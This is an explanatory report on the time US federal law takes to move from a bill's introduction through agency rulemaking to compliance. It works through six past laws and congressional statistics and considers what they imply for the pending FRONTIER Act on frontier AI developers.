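# How long federal regulation takes in the United States, from a bill's introduction to binding rules, and what that means for AI

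## What has to happen before a federal bill binds anyone?

Federal regulation usually comes in two layers. Congress passes a statute, which often gives a federal agency the power to write rules (also called regulations) that fill in the details. A valid rule binds companies and courts to the same extent as a statute, according to *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research office.

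The *lead time* of a law is the interval from the day a member of Congress introduces the bill to the day regulated parties must comply. A lead time of several years may do little harm in a slow-moving industry, but AI companies release new systems every few months, so regulators could finish a rule after the systems that prompted it have gone out of use. The leading federal proposal on such systems, the FRONTIER Act, was still a bill in December 2026. It would regulate *frontier developers*, the companies that train the largest AI models. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, these are models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

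### From introduction to signature

Only a member of the House or Senate can introduce a bill. The chamber then refers it to the committee that handles the subject, and most bills go no further. Committees receive far more bills than they can take up, and the chair chooses among them. If the chair wants a bill to move, the committee may hold a hearing, though no rule requires one. The bill advances through a markup, a meeting where members vote on changes and then on whether to report the bill to the full chamber. The chamber must then schedule, debate and pass it. In the Senate this normally takes *cloture*, a vote to limit debate that usually needs 60 of the 100 senators, so a bill with majority support can fail without reaching a final vote.

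Both chambers must pass the same text. Usually the second chamber accepts the first chamber's version. Otherwise they exchange amended versions until one accepts the other's, or they appoint a conference committee to negotiate a compromise. The agreed text goes to the president, who has 10 days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. The bill becomes law (*enactment*) when the president signs it, when the 10 days pass without a signature while Congress remains available to receive a veto, or when two-thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto.

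The Congressional Research Service stresses in *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) that bills often depart from this order. Members of the House and Senate frequently introduce matching bills that move at the same time. A measure can also become law as part of a different bill. Sponsors who cannot get a separate vote try to attach their text to a *must-pass bill*, one that Congress expects to enact every year, usually the annual defense authorization. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that lawmakers were circulating language on AI chip exports for this purpose that month.

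### From the statute to a finished rule

Congress normally permits a program in one law, called an *authorization*, and funds it in another, called an *appropriation*. It can also use an appropriation to stop a rule, by forbidding an agency to spend any money on developing or enforcing it. Once an agency has funding, it has to hire people who can do the work, which is much harder for a new office than for an established regulator.

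The agency then writes the rule, normally through *notice-and-comment rulemaking* under the Administrative Procedure Act. It publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and accepts comments from anyone, typically for at least 30 days. It reads the comments, changes the proposal where it sees reason to, and publishes a final rule with its responses.

If the rule is significant, the agency must also send it to the White House before publishing the proposal and again before publishing the final rule. In this step, called *OIRA review*, staff at the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs check the agency's analysis of costs and benefits and ask whether the rule fits the president's policies. Other agencies with an interest in the subject can comment at the same time. *Reg Map 2020* (2020), the official flowchart of the process, tells agencies to schedule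 at least 90 days for the review, although the office may agree to less in an emergency.

Congress lets an agency skip notice and comment under the *good cause exception* if the agency finds them impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest and publishes its reasons. The agency then often issues an *interim final rule*, which takes effect without a prior proposal, and usually invites comments afterward. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, describes another variant for routine matters, the *direct final rule*, in *Federal Rulemaking* (2026). A direct final rule takes effect on a stated date unless someone submits an adverse comment, in which case the agency must withdraw it and either start again with a proposal or drop the rule.

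A final rule has an *effective date*, when it becomes law, and a *compliance date*, when regulated parties must meet its requirements. The agency may set the compliance date much later than the effective date. By default, the effective date is at least 30 days after publication. For a *major rule*, it is normally 60 days after publication or after Congress receives the rule, whichever is later. A rule is major if OIRA finds it likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, raise costs or prices greatly, or significantly harm such things as competition, employment or innovation.

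Agencies sometimes confuse the two dates. In January 2025 the Consumer Product Safety Commission published a rule on product certificates with two "effective dates" for different kinds of goods. The Office of the Federal Register allows only one, so the Commission had to issue a correction, *Certificates of Compliance; Correction*. The gap between the dates can be long. In *Uniform Compliance Date for Food Labeling Regulations* (2024), the Food and Drug Administration set January 1, 2028, as the compliance date for every food-labeling rule published in 2025 or 2026. A food company therefore gets almost three years to adapt to a rule published at the start of 2025 and about one year for a rule published at the end of 2026.

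### Three clocks

These steps fall into three consecutive periods, each ending on a date that anyone can look up. The *congressional clock* runs from introduction to enactment. The *agency clock* runs from enactment to publication of the final rule, and includes the appropriation, hiring and drafting. The *compliance clock* runs from publication to the compliance date. The lead time is the sum of the three.

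Suppose a senator introduces a bill that would bar warehouses from storing lithium batteries above a temperature limit. A new office inside an existing department would set that limit by rule, and the rule would turn out to be a major one.

| Date | Event | Time on the clock |
|---|---|---|
| March 1, 2027 | A senator introduces the bill | Congressional clock starts |
| September 1, 2028 | The president signs it | 18 months; agency clock starts |
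| June 1, 2029 | The department sends a draft proposal to OIRA | 9 months |
| September 1, 2029 | The proposal appears in the Federal Register | 12 months |
| November 1, 2029 | The comment period closes | 14 months |
| June 1, 2030 | The revised rule goes to OIRA | 21 months |
| September 1, 2030 | The final rule appears | 24 months; compliance clock starts |
| October 31, 2030 | The rule takes effect | 2 months |
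| September 1, 2031 | Warehouses must comply | 12 months |

The lead time is 18 + 24 + 12 = 54 months, or four and a half years.

The table leaves out the time needed to fund and staff the new office. If the appropriation arrived four months after the signature, recruitment took another eight, and drafting had to wait for both, the agency stage would take 36 months instead of 24. The department avoids the extra year because it has its own lawyers and engineers, and the budget to lend them to the office on the day of enactment. They write the proposal while the office recruits, and the new staff arrive as the comments start to come in. A department with nobody to lend would publish its final rule in September 2031, and warehouses would comply a year later than in the table.

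Other steps must happen in order. Nobody can comment on a proposal before the agency publishes it, and the agency cannot answer comments before it receives them. The 60-day wait for a major rule adds no time here, because it runs during the year that warehouses get to prepare. Warehouse owners could start preparing in September 2029, when they first see the proposed limit. That would be a risk, because an agency may change a proposal substantially as long as the final rule is a logical outgrowth of it and the public had adequate notice that such changes were possible.

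### Duties that need no rule

The time an agency takes matters only if the duty depends on a rule. Congress could have set the limit in the warehouse bill itself, barring warehouses from storing lithium batteries above 30 degrees Celsius starting January 1, 2029. That would be a *self-executing duty*, one that Congress writes into the statute and that binds on a stated date without any agency rule. If the bill were introduced and signed on the same dates as before, warehouses would have to comply four months after enactment, which is 22 months after introduction instead of 54.

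Both designs are common in American law. Adam Samaha's *Self-Executing Statutes in the Administrative State* (2017) finds self-executing provisions in the Controlled Substances Act of 1970 and in the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform of 2010. These provisions create binding law even if the agency loses in court or never acts. Parts of the Clean Air Act of 1970 and the Affordable Care Act of 2010 create no such duty until an agency has successfully done its part. Samaha adds that the distinction can be hard to maintain in practice. A statute might require "reasonable" cooling from a fixed date and leave an agency to define the word later. Warehouse operators would then have a duty from that date but only a rough idea of what it requires.

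Congress delegates despite the delay mainly for agencies' expertise. Few legislators know the temperature at which a stored battery becomes dangerous, and if they write 30 degrees into the statute when the right number is 25, correcting it takes another act of Congress. An agency can revise its own rule, though slowly. Delegation also lets Congress agree on a goal without settling every detail. Critics object to this because the officials who then settle the details answer to voters less directly than members of Congress do. One weakness of a self-executing duty is that it binds on the stated date whether or not anyone is yet in place to enforce it.

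A single statute can contain duties of both kinds, so it can have several lead times. Some delegated duties have no fixed timetable. Congress requires some rules and only permits others, and the Congressional Research Service found in *Rulemaking Requirements and Authorities* that fewer than 40% of Dodd-Frank's rulemaking provisions indicated when the rule was due or when it should take effect. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act sets 180-day deadlines for three rulemakings, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the act's two lead sponsors.

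### Two years to pass, and two possible starting dates

A bill also lapses if it is still pending at the final adjournment of the Congress in which it was introduced, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Sessions, Adjournments, and Recesses of Congress* (2016). A Congress lasts two years, and the current one runs from January 3, 2025 to January 3, 2027, according to Ballotpedia's *119th United States Congress*. Bills remain pending through recesses and the break between the two annual sessions, so a bill that a committee reported in the first year can still receive a floor vote in the second.

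That adjournment tends to come late. Between the November election and the end of the term, Congress meets in a "lame duck" session, in which defeated and retiring members still vote. In eight of the past nine Congresses, that session ran into the new year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Lame Duck Sessions of Congress, 1935-2024*. A bill passed in the last days can become law after that Congress ends, because the president still has the full 10 days to sign it. But if the 10 days run out after January 3 without a signature, the bill fails rather than becoming law, because the Congress that could have received a veto no longer exists.

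If a bill lapses, its sponsor or any other member of Congress may introduce the same text in the next Congress, where it gets a new number and starts again in committee. Sponsors often do this, but many of their attempts fail. Nextgov's *Seven Government Tech Bills that Died in Congress* (2019) reported that hundreds of bills were lapsing as the 115th Congress ended and predicted that many would never return.

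A law whose bill was reintroduced has two possible starting dates. If the senator had first introduced the warehouse bill in March 2025 and it had lapsed, the lead time would be 78 months from that introduction and 54 months from the second. Lead times in this report run from the measure's introduction in the Congress that enacted it, even if it became law as part of a must-pass bill. That date is on the public record, while identifying a law's earliest version requires judging how much two texts must share to count as the same proposal. This choice makes Congress look faster because it leaves out the years of failed attempts, so where a recognizable earlier version exists, the report also gives the lead time from that version's introduction alongside the main figure.

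The FRONTIER Act will probably need two start dates. Its sponsors introduced it on July 23, 2026, according to the date on the announcement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Unless Congress passes it within weeks, it will lapse in early January. According to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, Trahan was already reworking the text in November and might go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican co-author. If a version is introduced in 2027, its time in Congress would be counted from that new date, with the July 2026 date kept alongside it.

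## How long have past federal laws taken, from bill to compliance?

Some duties in the six laws below became binding within six months of the bill's introduction. Another duty will have taken 18 years if its current compliance date holds. The list deliberately includes three slow laws and three fast ones, so it shows how widely the times vary but can't be used to estimate an average or the odds that a new law will be slow.

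### Rear-view cameras

In October 2002, a father on Long Island backed his SUV over his two-year-old son, Cameron Gulbransen, whom he could not see. The Cameron Gulbransen Kids Transportation Safety Act required the Department of Transportation to set a standard for what drivers must be able to see behind their vehicles. Representative Jan Schakowsky introduced it on February 27, 2007, and President George W. Bush signed it on February 28, 2008. An earlier version from 2005 had lapsed when the previous Congress ended, and counting from that version would add about two years.

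The act gave the department three years, until February 28, 2011, to publish a final rule. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the part of the department that writes vehicle standards, asked for early comments in March 2009. It published a proposal on December 7, 2010, less than three months before the final rule was due. The proposal would in practice have required a camera and a screen in every new car.

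The department sent a draft final rule to OIRA in November 2011, where it remained under review for about 19 months until the department withdrew it in June 2013. Such reviews normally take about three months. The act allowed the secretary of transportation to set a new deadline by explaining the delay to Congress, and successive letters eventually moved it to January 2015.

The problem was the cost of the cameras, which NHTSA estimated in the final rule at $546 million to $620 million a year. It estimated that they would prevent 58 to 69 deaths a year once every vehicle had one. By its own figures, the costs were well above the benefits it could express in money. NHTSA went ahead because Congress had ordered a standard, and because it thought the figures didn't reflect how much it matters that many of the victims are small children and the driver is often a parent.

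In September 2013 Cameron's father, another parent and several safety groups sued the department to force it to act. NHTSA issued the rule on March 31, 2014, just before the case was to be argued, and published it in the Federal Register on April 7. The timing suggests the suit helped, though the department had already promised a rule by January 2015.

Carmakers then had about four years to comply fully. The rule covered 10% of the vehicles they built from May 1, 2016, 40% from May 1, 2017, and all of them from May 1, 2018. It took a little over 11 years to get from the bill's introduction to full compliance.

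The same act also imposed a requirement that took effect without an agency rule. Cars with automatic transmissions built for sale after September 1, 2010, had to have an interlock that keeps the car in park until the driver presses the brake, so that a child playing with the gear lever cannot set it rolling. This requirement took effect on time, more than seven years before the camera rule applied to every new car. The comparison somewhat overstates the statute's effect, because the major carmakers had agreed in 2006 to fit the interlock by about that date anyway. Many of them also installed cameras before the rule required it. NHTSA expected nearly three-quarters of new vehicles to have a camera by 2018 even without a rule, so the delay mattered mainly for buyers of the remaining models.

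### Data on small-business lending

Section 1071 of the Dodd-Frank Act requires lenders to collect data on credit applications from small businesses, including women- and minority-owned ones, and report it to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). Congress wanted the data to enforce fair-lending law and identify where small businesses need credit. Representative Barney Frank introduced the bill that became Dodd-Frank on December 2, 2009, and President Barack Obama signed it on July 21, 2010, less than eight months later.

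Congress set no deadline for the section 1071 rule. The statute says that lenders "shall" collect the data, which could be read as requiring them to do so even without a rule. But in April 2011, lawyers for the Bureau, which Dodd-Frank had created but which had not yet opened, told lenders that they did not have to start until a rule existed. Any delay in issuing the rule therefore also delayed the duty to collect data.

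The Bureau had to write other Dodd-Frank rules that, unlike this one, had deadlines, and it left this one for later. The first milestones listed in CFPB's *Small business lending rulemaking* are from May 10, 2017, almost seven years after enactment, when the Bureau held a field hearing in Los Angeles and issued a request for information. The request received 17 comments.

In 2019 the California Reinvestment Coalition, a community group, sued the Bureau over the delay. A settlement the next year set a court-supervised timetable for the rule, and the work sped up at once. The Bureau released an outline on September 15, 2020, and convened a panel to hear from small lenders on October 15, both on the dates set in the settlement. It issued a proposal on September 1, 2021, which drew about 2,100 comments, about 650 of them detailed letters. It issued the final rule on March 30, 2023, one day before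 the court's deadline. The Bureau had taken ten years to reach an outline, and it finished the rule two and a half years later.

The rule appeared in the Federal Register on May 31, 2023, and lenders challenged it in federal court in Texas. On July 31 that court barred the Bureau from enforcing it against the plaintiffs while the Supreme Court considered whether the Bureau's funding was constitutional. In October the court extended the order to all lenders. The Supreme Court upheld the funding in May 2024, and the Bureau then moved every compliance date back by 290 days to make up for the time lost.

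More stays followed in early 2025. CFPB's *Small Business Lending under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2025) lists three, from a federal appeals court and from trial courts in Kentucky and Florida. The stays protected only the lenders that had sued or joined the suits. The Bureau postponed the compliance dates for all lenders by about another year, first through an interim final rule in June 2025 under the good cause exception and then through a final rule in October.

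| Small-business loans a year | 2023 rule | 2024 postponement | 2025 postponement | 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 2,500 | October 1, 2024 | July 18, 2025 | July 1, 2026 | January 1, 2028 |
| 500 to 2,499 | April 1, 2025 | January 16, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028, if at least 1,000 |
| 100 to 499 | January 1, 2026 | October 18, 2026 | October 1, 2027 | No duty |

(The text of the 2025 rule gives 2027 as the year of the smallest lenders' second date, while its own table gives 2026. The table is right, since 290 days after January 1, 2026, is October 18 of that year.)

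Community groups objected that lenders and software vendors had already spent money preparing and now faced uncertainty. Trade associations replied that uniform dates were fairer than separate timetables for those who sued and those who did not. The Bureau sided with the trade associations and said it also needed the time to reconsider the rule itself.

CFPB's *Small Business Lending Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), issued on May 1, 2026, raises the threshold for coverage from 100 loans a year to 1,000 and lowers the revenue limit for a small business from $5 million to $1 million. It no longer covers agricultural loans, merchant cash advances or small-dollar loans. Lenders no longer have to report a loan's price or why they refused an application. All lenders still covered must comply from January 1, 2028. According to GAO's *Small Business Lending Under the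 Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the Bureau expects lenders to save $166 million to $181 million a year, and concedes that less data will be available for enforcing fair-lending law.

The Bureau attributes the change to the lawsuits and to complaints from smaller lenders. The lawsuits did cause delay, but smaller lenders had made the same complaints about the 2021 proposal, and the Bureau's earlier leaders had read them and gone ahead. The difference this time was a new administration. In the new rule, the Bureau cites an executive order of January 20, 2025, as a reason for changing the demographic questions.

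The Bureau also argues that it should have started small. It points to a similar law on mortgage data, which Congress passed in 1975. The Federal Reserve's first regulations, written in 1976, covered few lenders and few data points, and regulators expanded them over the following decades. The example is a good one, but it also reflects poorly on the Bureau's record. A narrow rule in 2012 or 2013 could have produced more than a decade of data by now, but no lender has yet had to report anything under section 1071.

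### Reports of cyberattacks

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) will require companies in sectors such as energy, health care and finance to report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. They will report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security.

Congress moved quickly, taking five and a half months from introduction to enactment. In May 2021, a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline, a major fuel line to the East Coast. Senators Gary Peters and Rob Portman introduced a reporting bill on September 28. They failed to get it into that year's defense authorization, but a version of it went into the government spending law that President Joe Biden signed on March 15, 2022, less than three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine.

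The statute then gave CISA three and a half years to issue a final rule. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), CISA had to publish a proposal by March 15, 2024, and a final rule within 18 months of the proposal. The proposal appeared in the Federal Register on April 4, 2024, about three weeks late, which made the final rule due in early October 2025.

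CISA had drawn the proposal broadly. It estimated that about 316,000 entities would have to report, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). Many commenters wanted fewer companies covered, clearer definitions, and a way to avoid reporting the same attack to several regulators. These requests are hard to settle quickly because the last one depends on what other agencies already require.

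The administration changed while CISA was still working through the comments. In August 2025, two months before the deadline, the government postponed the final rule to May 2026 in its regulatory agenda, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Agency Pushes Data Breach Reporting Final Rule to 2026* (2025). CISA then scheduled town hall meetings for March 9 through April 2, 2026, to hear from industry again. Homeland Security's funding lapsed before the meetings could take place, so CISA canceled those dates and warned that the lapse would probably delay the rule as well, in a notice that appears in Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026).

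The meetings took place in June, after the department's funding was restored. By then CISA was aiming for September, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). It missed that date too and sent the final rule to OIRA on October 1. The rule was still under review on November 11, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). That was more than a year after the statutory deadline and almost 56 months after enactment.

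If OIRA takes the usual 90 days, its review will end around the turn of the year. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) forecasts that the rule will take effect in early 2027. The final rule will set the date when companies must start reporting.

CIRCIA sets no date for the reporting duties to begin if the rule is late, so each month of delay in CISA's rule delays the duties by a month. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA. Companies can report voluntarily, and on November 9 CISA released a more detailed form for them.

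### Corporate accounting after Enron

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 has a reputation for speed, but only some of its provisions earned it. Enron, an energy company that had hidden its debts, went bankrupt in December 2001. Representative Michael Oxley introduced his accounting bill on February 14, 2002, and the House passed it in April. Senator Paul Sarbanes had a stricter bill, but its prospects were uncertain until June 25, when the telephone company WorldCom admitted it had misreported $3.8 billion in expenses. The Senate passed its version 97 to 0 on July 15. Both chambers approved the compromise on July 25, and President Bush signed it on July 30.

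Section 906 requires a certification for each financial report and makes it a crime for a chief executive or chief financial officer to certify a report knowing that it is false. The requirement took effect the day the law was signed, in time for the quarterly reports that many companies had to file in mid-August.

Section 302 requires a second, more detailed certification. The officers must state that they have read the report, that to their knowledge it is not misleading, and that they have evaluated the company's procedures for gathering the information in it. This certification required a rule from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which Congress gave 30 days. The SEC issued the rule on August 28, 2002, and it took effect the next day, which was the deadline.

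A month is unusually fast for a federal rule. The SEC managed it because it had started work before the law existed. It had proposed its own certification rule in June, and later that month it had ordered the heads of 947 large companies to swear to the accuracy of their recent reports. When the act passed, the SEC already had a draft and public comments on it, which it had to adapt to the new text. The rule was also easy to comply with at first, since two people only had to sign a statement about a report the company was already preparing.

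Section 404 requires management to assess the company's internal controls, the checks meant to keep errors and fraud out of its accounts, and requires an outside auditor to give an opinion on them. Congress set no deadline for the SEC's rule. The SEC adopted it in June 2003, about 10 months after enactment, and at first required large companies to comply for fiscal years ending on or after June 15, 2004. It later moved that date to November 15, 2004, partly because the standard for the new audits wasn't finished until June 2004.

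Companies with less than $75 million of shares in public hands never had to file the audits. The original date was April 15, 2005, but the SEC postponed it six times, as small companies complained that the cost was out of proportion to their size. The last postponement, in October 2009, set the date at June 15, 2010, and the SEC said there would be no more. Five weeks after that date, before any of these companies had to file an audit, Dodd-Frank exempted them permanently. They did have to produce management's assessment, for fiscal years ending on or after December 15, 2007.

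Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act at the height of a scandal and almost without opposition. Some of its duties applied immediately, others after a month or about two years, and some never took effect. By the time the expensive audits were due from small companies, Enron's collapse was years in the past and the cost to those companies was imminent.

### Intimate images online

The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. It also requires websites and apps that host users' content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person in it.

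Senator Ted Cruz first introduced the Take It Down Act with Senator Amy Klobuchar on June 18, 2024. The Senate passed it that December without a recorded vote. Its supporters then got the text into a year-end spending bill, but the deal on that bill collapsed, and the Act expired when the 118th Congress ended. Cruz reintroduced it on January 16, 2025. The Senate passed it on February 13, the House passed it on April 28 by 409 to 2, and President Donald Trump signed it on May 19, four months after the second introduction.

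The second attempt was quick because lawmakers had already done the drafting and bargaining during the first. It also helped that the bill had a narrow subject, that Melania Trump campaigned for it, and that the victims were sympathetic, among them teenage girls whose classmates had made fake nude pictures of them.

The criminal ban took effect the day the bill was signed. Platforms had one year, until May 19, 2026, to set up a way to receive removal requests and act on them. The Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer-protection agency, enforces the removal duty, but it did not have to write a rule first, so rulemaking added no time. The platforms' deadline came 16 months after the bill's second introduction and 23 months after its first.

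This design left open how hard platforms must look for copies of an image. The act requires "reasonable efforts" to find and remove them, and no regulation defines that standard. Civil-liberties groups warned that platforms facing a 48-hour limit would take down lawful material rather than investigate each request, and that the act has no strong penalty for false requests. A rulemaking would have let these groups argue for safeguards before the duty took effect, but it would very probably have delayed the duty well past May 2026.

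### Stablecoins

A stablecoin is a digital token whose issuer promises to redeem it at a fixed value, usually one dollar. The GENIUS Act of 2025 lets only approved issuers sell payment stablecoins in the United States and requires them to back every token with dollars or similarly liquid assets.

Senator Bill Hagerty introduced the GENIUS Act on February 4, 2025, and introduced revised versions under new bill numbers in March and May. The Senate's first vote on cloture, which limits debate, failed on May 8, and a second succeeded on May 19 after further negotiation. The Senate passed the bill on June 17 and the House on July 17, and Trump signed it the next day. Congress took five and a half months from the first bill's introduction to final passage.

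A House committee had already approved a different stablecoin bill in July 2023, and much of the basic design was familiar by 2025. If the two bills count as one proposal, the lead time is about 42 months instead of the 23 in the table below.

Unlike the companies in the earlier cases, much of the crypto industry wanted this law, because it would give stablecoins a recognized legal status. The sponsors also left a dispute over interest partly unsettled. The act bans issuers from paying interest but does not stop trading platforms from paying rewards to customers who hold the tokens. Banks fear those rewards will draw away deposits. According to The Block's *First out the gate* (2026), the dispute became a major point of contention over a broader crypto bill, the CLARITY Act, which stalled after failing a procedural vote in the Senate.

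The GENIUS Act gave regulators one year, until July 18, 2026, to issue their rules, but none finished a stablecoin rule by then. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks and will oversee many of the new issuers, finished first. It announced its proposal on February 25, 2026, seven months after enactment. The proposal drew about 328 comments, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *US bank regulator OCC sets out stablecoin rules under the GENIUS Act* (2026), and the OCC issued the final rule on October 21, three months after the deadline.

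The OCC also dropped a presumption that could have delayed its rule. It had proposed to presume that some arrangements in which an affiliate or partner pays the rewards evaded the interest ban. Under the final rule, it will judge each arrangement on its facts. The change got the rule out but left issuers less sure of what they may do.

The missed deadline caused less delay than CISA's because Congress wrote a fallback date into the statute. The act takes effect 18 months after enactment, on January 18, 2027, or 120 days after the main regulators issue final rules, whichever comes first. If they had issued rules on the deadline, the act would have taken effect on November 15, 2026. But 120 days after the OCC's rule is February 18, 2027, so the fallback date applies. Missing the deadline therefore postponed the law by about two months, and further agency delays cannot postpone it again.

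A fallback date does not guarantee that agencies will finish the rules by then, though. When the OCC published its final rule, the other federal agencies were still working on theirs. The rules against money laundering had only been proposed, in June. According to The Paypers' *OCC finalises GENIUS Act rule for stablecoin issuers* (2026), issuers will probably get their federal obligations in at least two stages.

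Issuers also need approval before they can sell tokens under the act. Three months before the act's effective date, the OCC had not said when it would start taking applications, according to National Law Review's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rule* (2026). It planned to consider requests to waive the approval requirement. If many issuers need a waiver in January, the law will take effect on the date Congress chose with part of its licensing system unfinished.

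### The six laws on the three clocks

Congress passed each of these six laws within a year, counting from introduction in the Congress that passed it, so the large differences in how long they took arose after the president signed. The times in Congress are short partly because the sample includes only bills that became law.

Shocking events seem to have helped bills through Congress but done much less to speed up the agencies. A child's death led to the camera law and a pipeline attack led to CIRCIA, but both laws then spent years in rulemaking. The duties that became binding quickly left the agency little to decide first, because Congress had written the duty and a date into the statute or the agency already had a draft ready. The GENIUS Act is a partial exception, since the OCC had a great deal to write, but the statute fixed the latest starting date regardless.

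Parents and community groups used lawsuits to get agencies to issue the camera and lending rules, and lenders then used them to delay compliance with the lending rule. A change of administration most clearly set back the lending rule. The evidence that it also set back the CIRCIA rule is weaker, because CISA also faced many objections and a funding lapse. Any rule that takes more than four years will usually still be in progress when a new administration takes office, so a slow start adds a risk of further delay.

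The quick duties may also have been easier to meet for reasons unrelated to how Congress wrote them. Signing a certification costs less than redesigning a car, and stablecoin issuers had reasons to want their law. If Congress had set a fixed date for companies to start reporting cyberattacks, they would have had to start on time, but quite possibly under definitions nobody had worked out.

Rows in the table can be off by 0.1 months because of rounding. For the Sarbanes-Oxley certifications and the GENIUS Act, the agency clock stops on the day the agency issued the rule, not the day it was published. The Take It Down Act needed no rule, so its compliance clock starts at enactment.

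| Law and duty | Congressional clock | Agency clock | Compliance clock | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulbransen Act: rear visibility in all new cars | 12.0 | 73.3 | 48.8 | 134.1 |
| Dodd-Frank, section 1071: lending data from the largest lenders | 7.6 | 154.3 | 55.1, if the 2028 date holds | 217.0 |
| CIRCIA: reports of cyberattacks | 5.5 | 55.9 by November 11, 2026, and still running | Not started | More than 61.4 |
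| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 302: certification by executives | 5.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 6.4 |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 404: audits of controls, large companies | 5.5 | 10.6 | 17.0 | 33.0 |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 404: audits of controls, small companies | 5.5 | 10.6 | Exempt since 2010 | Never bound |
| Take It Down Act: removal of images by platforms | 4.0 | None | 12.0 | 16.0 |
| GENIUS Act: stablecoin issuers under the OCC | 5.4 | 15.1 | 2.9 | 23.4 |

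## How long does Congress take, and what decides when a bill gets a vote?

Each of those six laws passed Congress within a year, but most bills never pass. In 2021 and 2022, members of the House and Senate introduced 15,234 bills and joint resolutions (which can become law in the same way), and 362 of them, or 2.4%, became public laws. The figures below come from Brookings' *Legislative Productivity in Congress and Workload*, with the two chambers' bills added together.

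| Congress | Introduced | Public laws | Share enacted | Average pages per law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80th (1947–48) | 10,797 | 906 | 8.4% | 2.5 |
| 100th (1987–88) | 9,588 | 713 | 7.4% | 6.8 |
| 110th (2007–08) | 11,179 | 460 | 4.1% | 16.7 |
| 116th (2019–20) | 14,342 | 344 | 2.4% | 24.5 |
| 117th (2021–22) | 15,234 | 362 | 2.4% | 24.2 |

Congress enacted about half as many laws in 2021–22 as in 1987–88, but their combined text was about 80% longer. It now puts more of its work into a few very large bills. For many sponsors, getting their text into one of those bills is more realistic than getting a separate vote.

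The 118th Congress (2023–24) enacted 274 laws, which Legis1, a site that tracks legislation, calls the lowest total in modern American history. The 119th had enacted 101 after 534 days, around June 21, 2026. According to Legis1's comparison, earlier Congresses nearly doubled their count between that point and the end of the term. The same growth would leave the 119th at about 200 laws, although Legis1 suggested that it might overtake the 118th.

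The share of bills enacted makes passage look somewhat harder than it is. Members often introduce the same text in both chambers, though only one of the two bills can become law, and they introduce many bills mainly to state a position. A bill also counts as a failure if Congress enacts its text as part of another bill. Last year's defense authorization included language from the Honoring Our Fallen Heroes Act, which concerns survivor benefits for the families of firefighters who die of job-related cancers, according to Ripon Advance's *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (2025). Because the proposal had been introduced as both a House bill and a Senate bill, it counts as two failures in the statistics.

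### Why an average time would mislead

The Brookings tables do not show how long each law took to pass. The six laws in the previous section spent a median of 5.5 months in Congress. Like that median, an average over every law would have *survivorship bias*, because it would leave out failed bills, which have no enactment date.

If members introduce 100 bills on the first day of a Congress and three become law, after 6, 9 and 15 months, those three took 10 months on average. That average is a poor forecast for a sponsor because it leaves out the 97 bills that did not become law. It also depends on when the count starts. If the slowest of the three had first been introduced two Congresses earlier and had lapsed twice, it would have taken 63 months from its first version, and the average would rise to 26 months.

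The two-year limit also hides any slowdown, because the measured time to pass a law can't be much longer than 24 months unless earlier versions of the bill are counted. If Congress became slower, more bills would expire and fewer would become law, but the average time for those that passed might hardly change.

A better way to judge a bill's prospects is to look at where it might get stuck.

### Committees

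The Speaker of the House, advised by the House parliamentarian, refers each new bill to every committee whose subject it touches, usually just one. If there are several, the Speaker names one as primary, and the others may work only on the parts in their own fields. The Speaker can give the others a deadline. The Senate almost always sends a bill to a single committee, based on the bill's main subject.

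A bill that goes to several committees needs the cooperation of their chairs, who may want different changes. AI bills are especially likely to face this problem because AI touches commerce, science, defense and the courts. In November 2026, some incoming Democratic committee leaders were lobbying against a proposed select panel on AI in order to protect their jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report cited by Lau and colleagues.

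Committee markups, the meetings where members amend a bill and vote on it, take little time. The House Armed Services Committee published its text of the fiscal 2027 defense authorization on May 26, 2026, according to MeriTalk's *House Unveils $1.15 Trillion Defense Bill for Fiscal 2027*. It approved the bill 44 to 12 nine days later, after considering about 70 amendments in one 14-hour session, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. Few bills move this fast, because few committees have an annual bill that everyone expects them to finish. For an ordinary bill, the long wait comes before the markup, because chairs rarely schedule one unless they expect to win the vote. Meanwhile, the sponsor has to find supporters and negotiate with opponents.

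After a committee votes to report a bill, it still has to file the bill before sending it to the floor, usually with a written report that explains each provision. The Congressional Budget Office normally prepares a cost estimate to go with the report. The Congressional Research Service notes that there can be a delay between the vote and the filing.

### Getting to the House floor

Reported bills go onto a calendar, but that only makes them eligible for a vote. The majority party's leaders decide which bills come up, and many never do.

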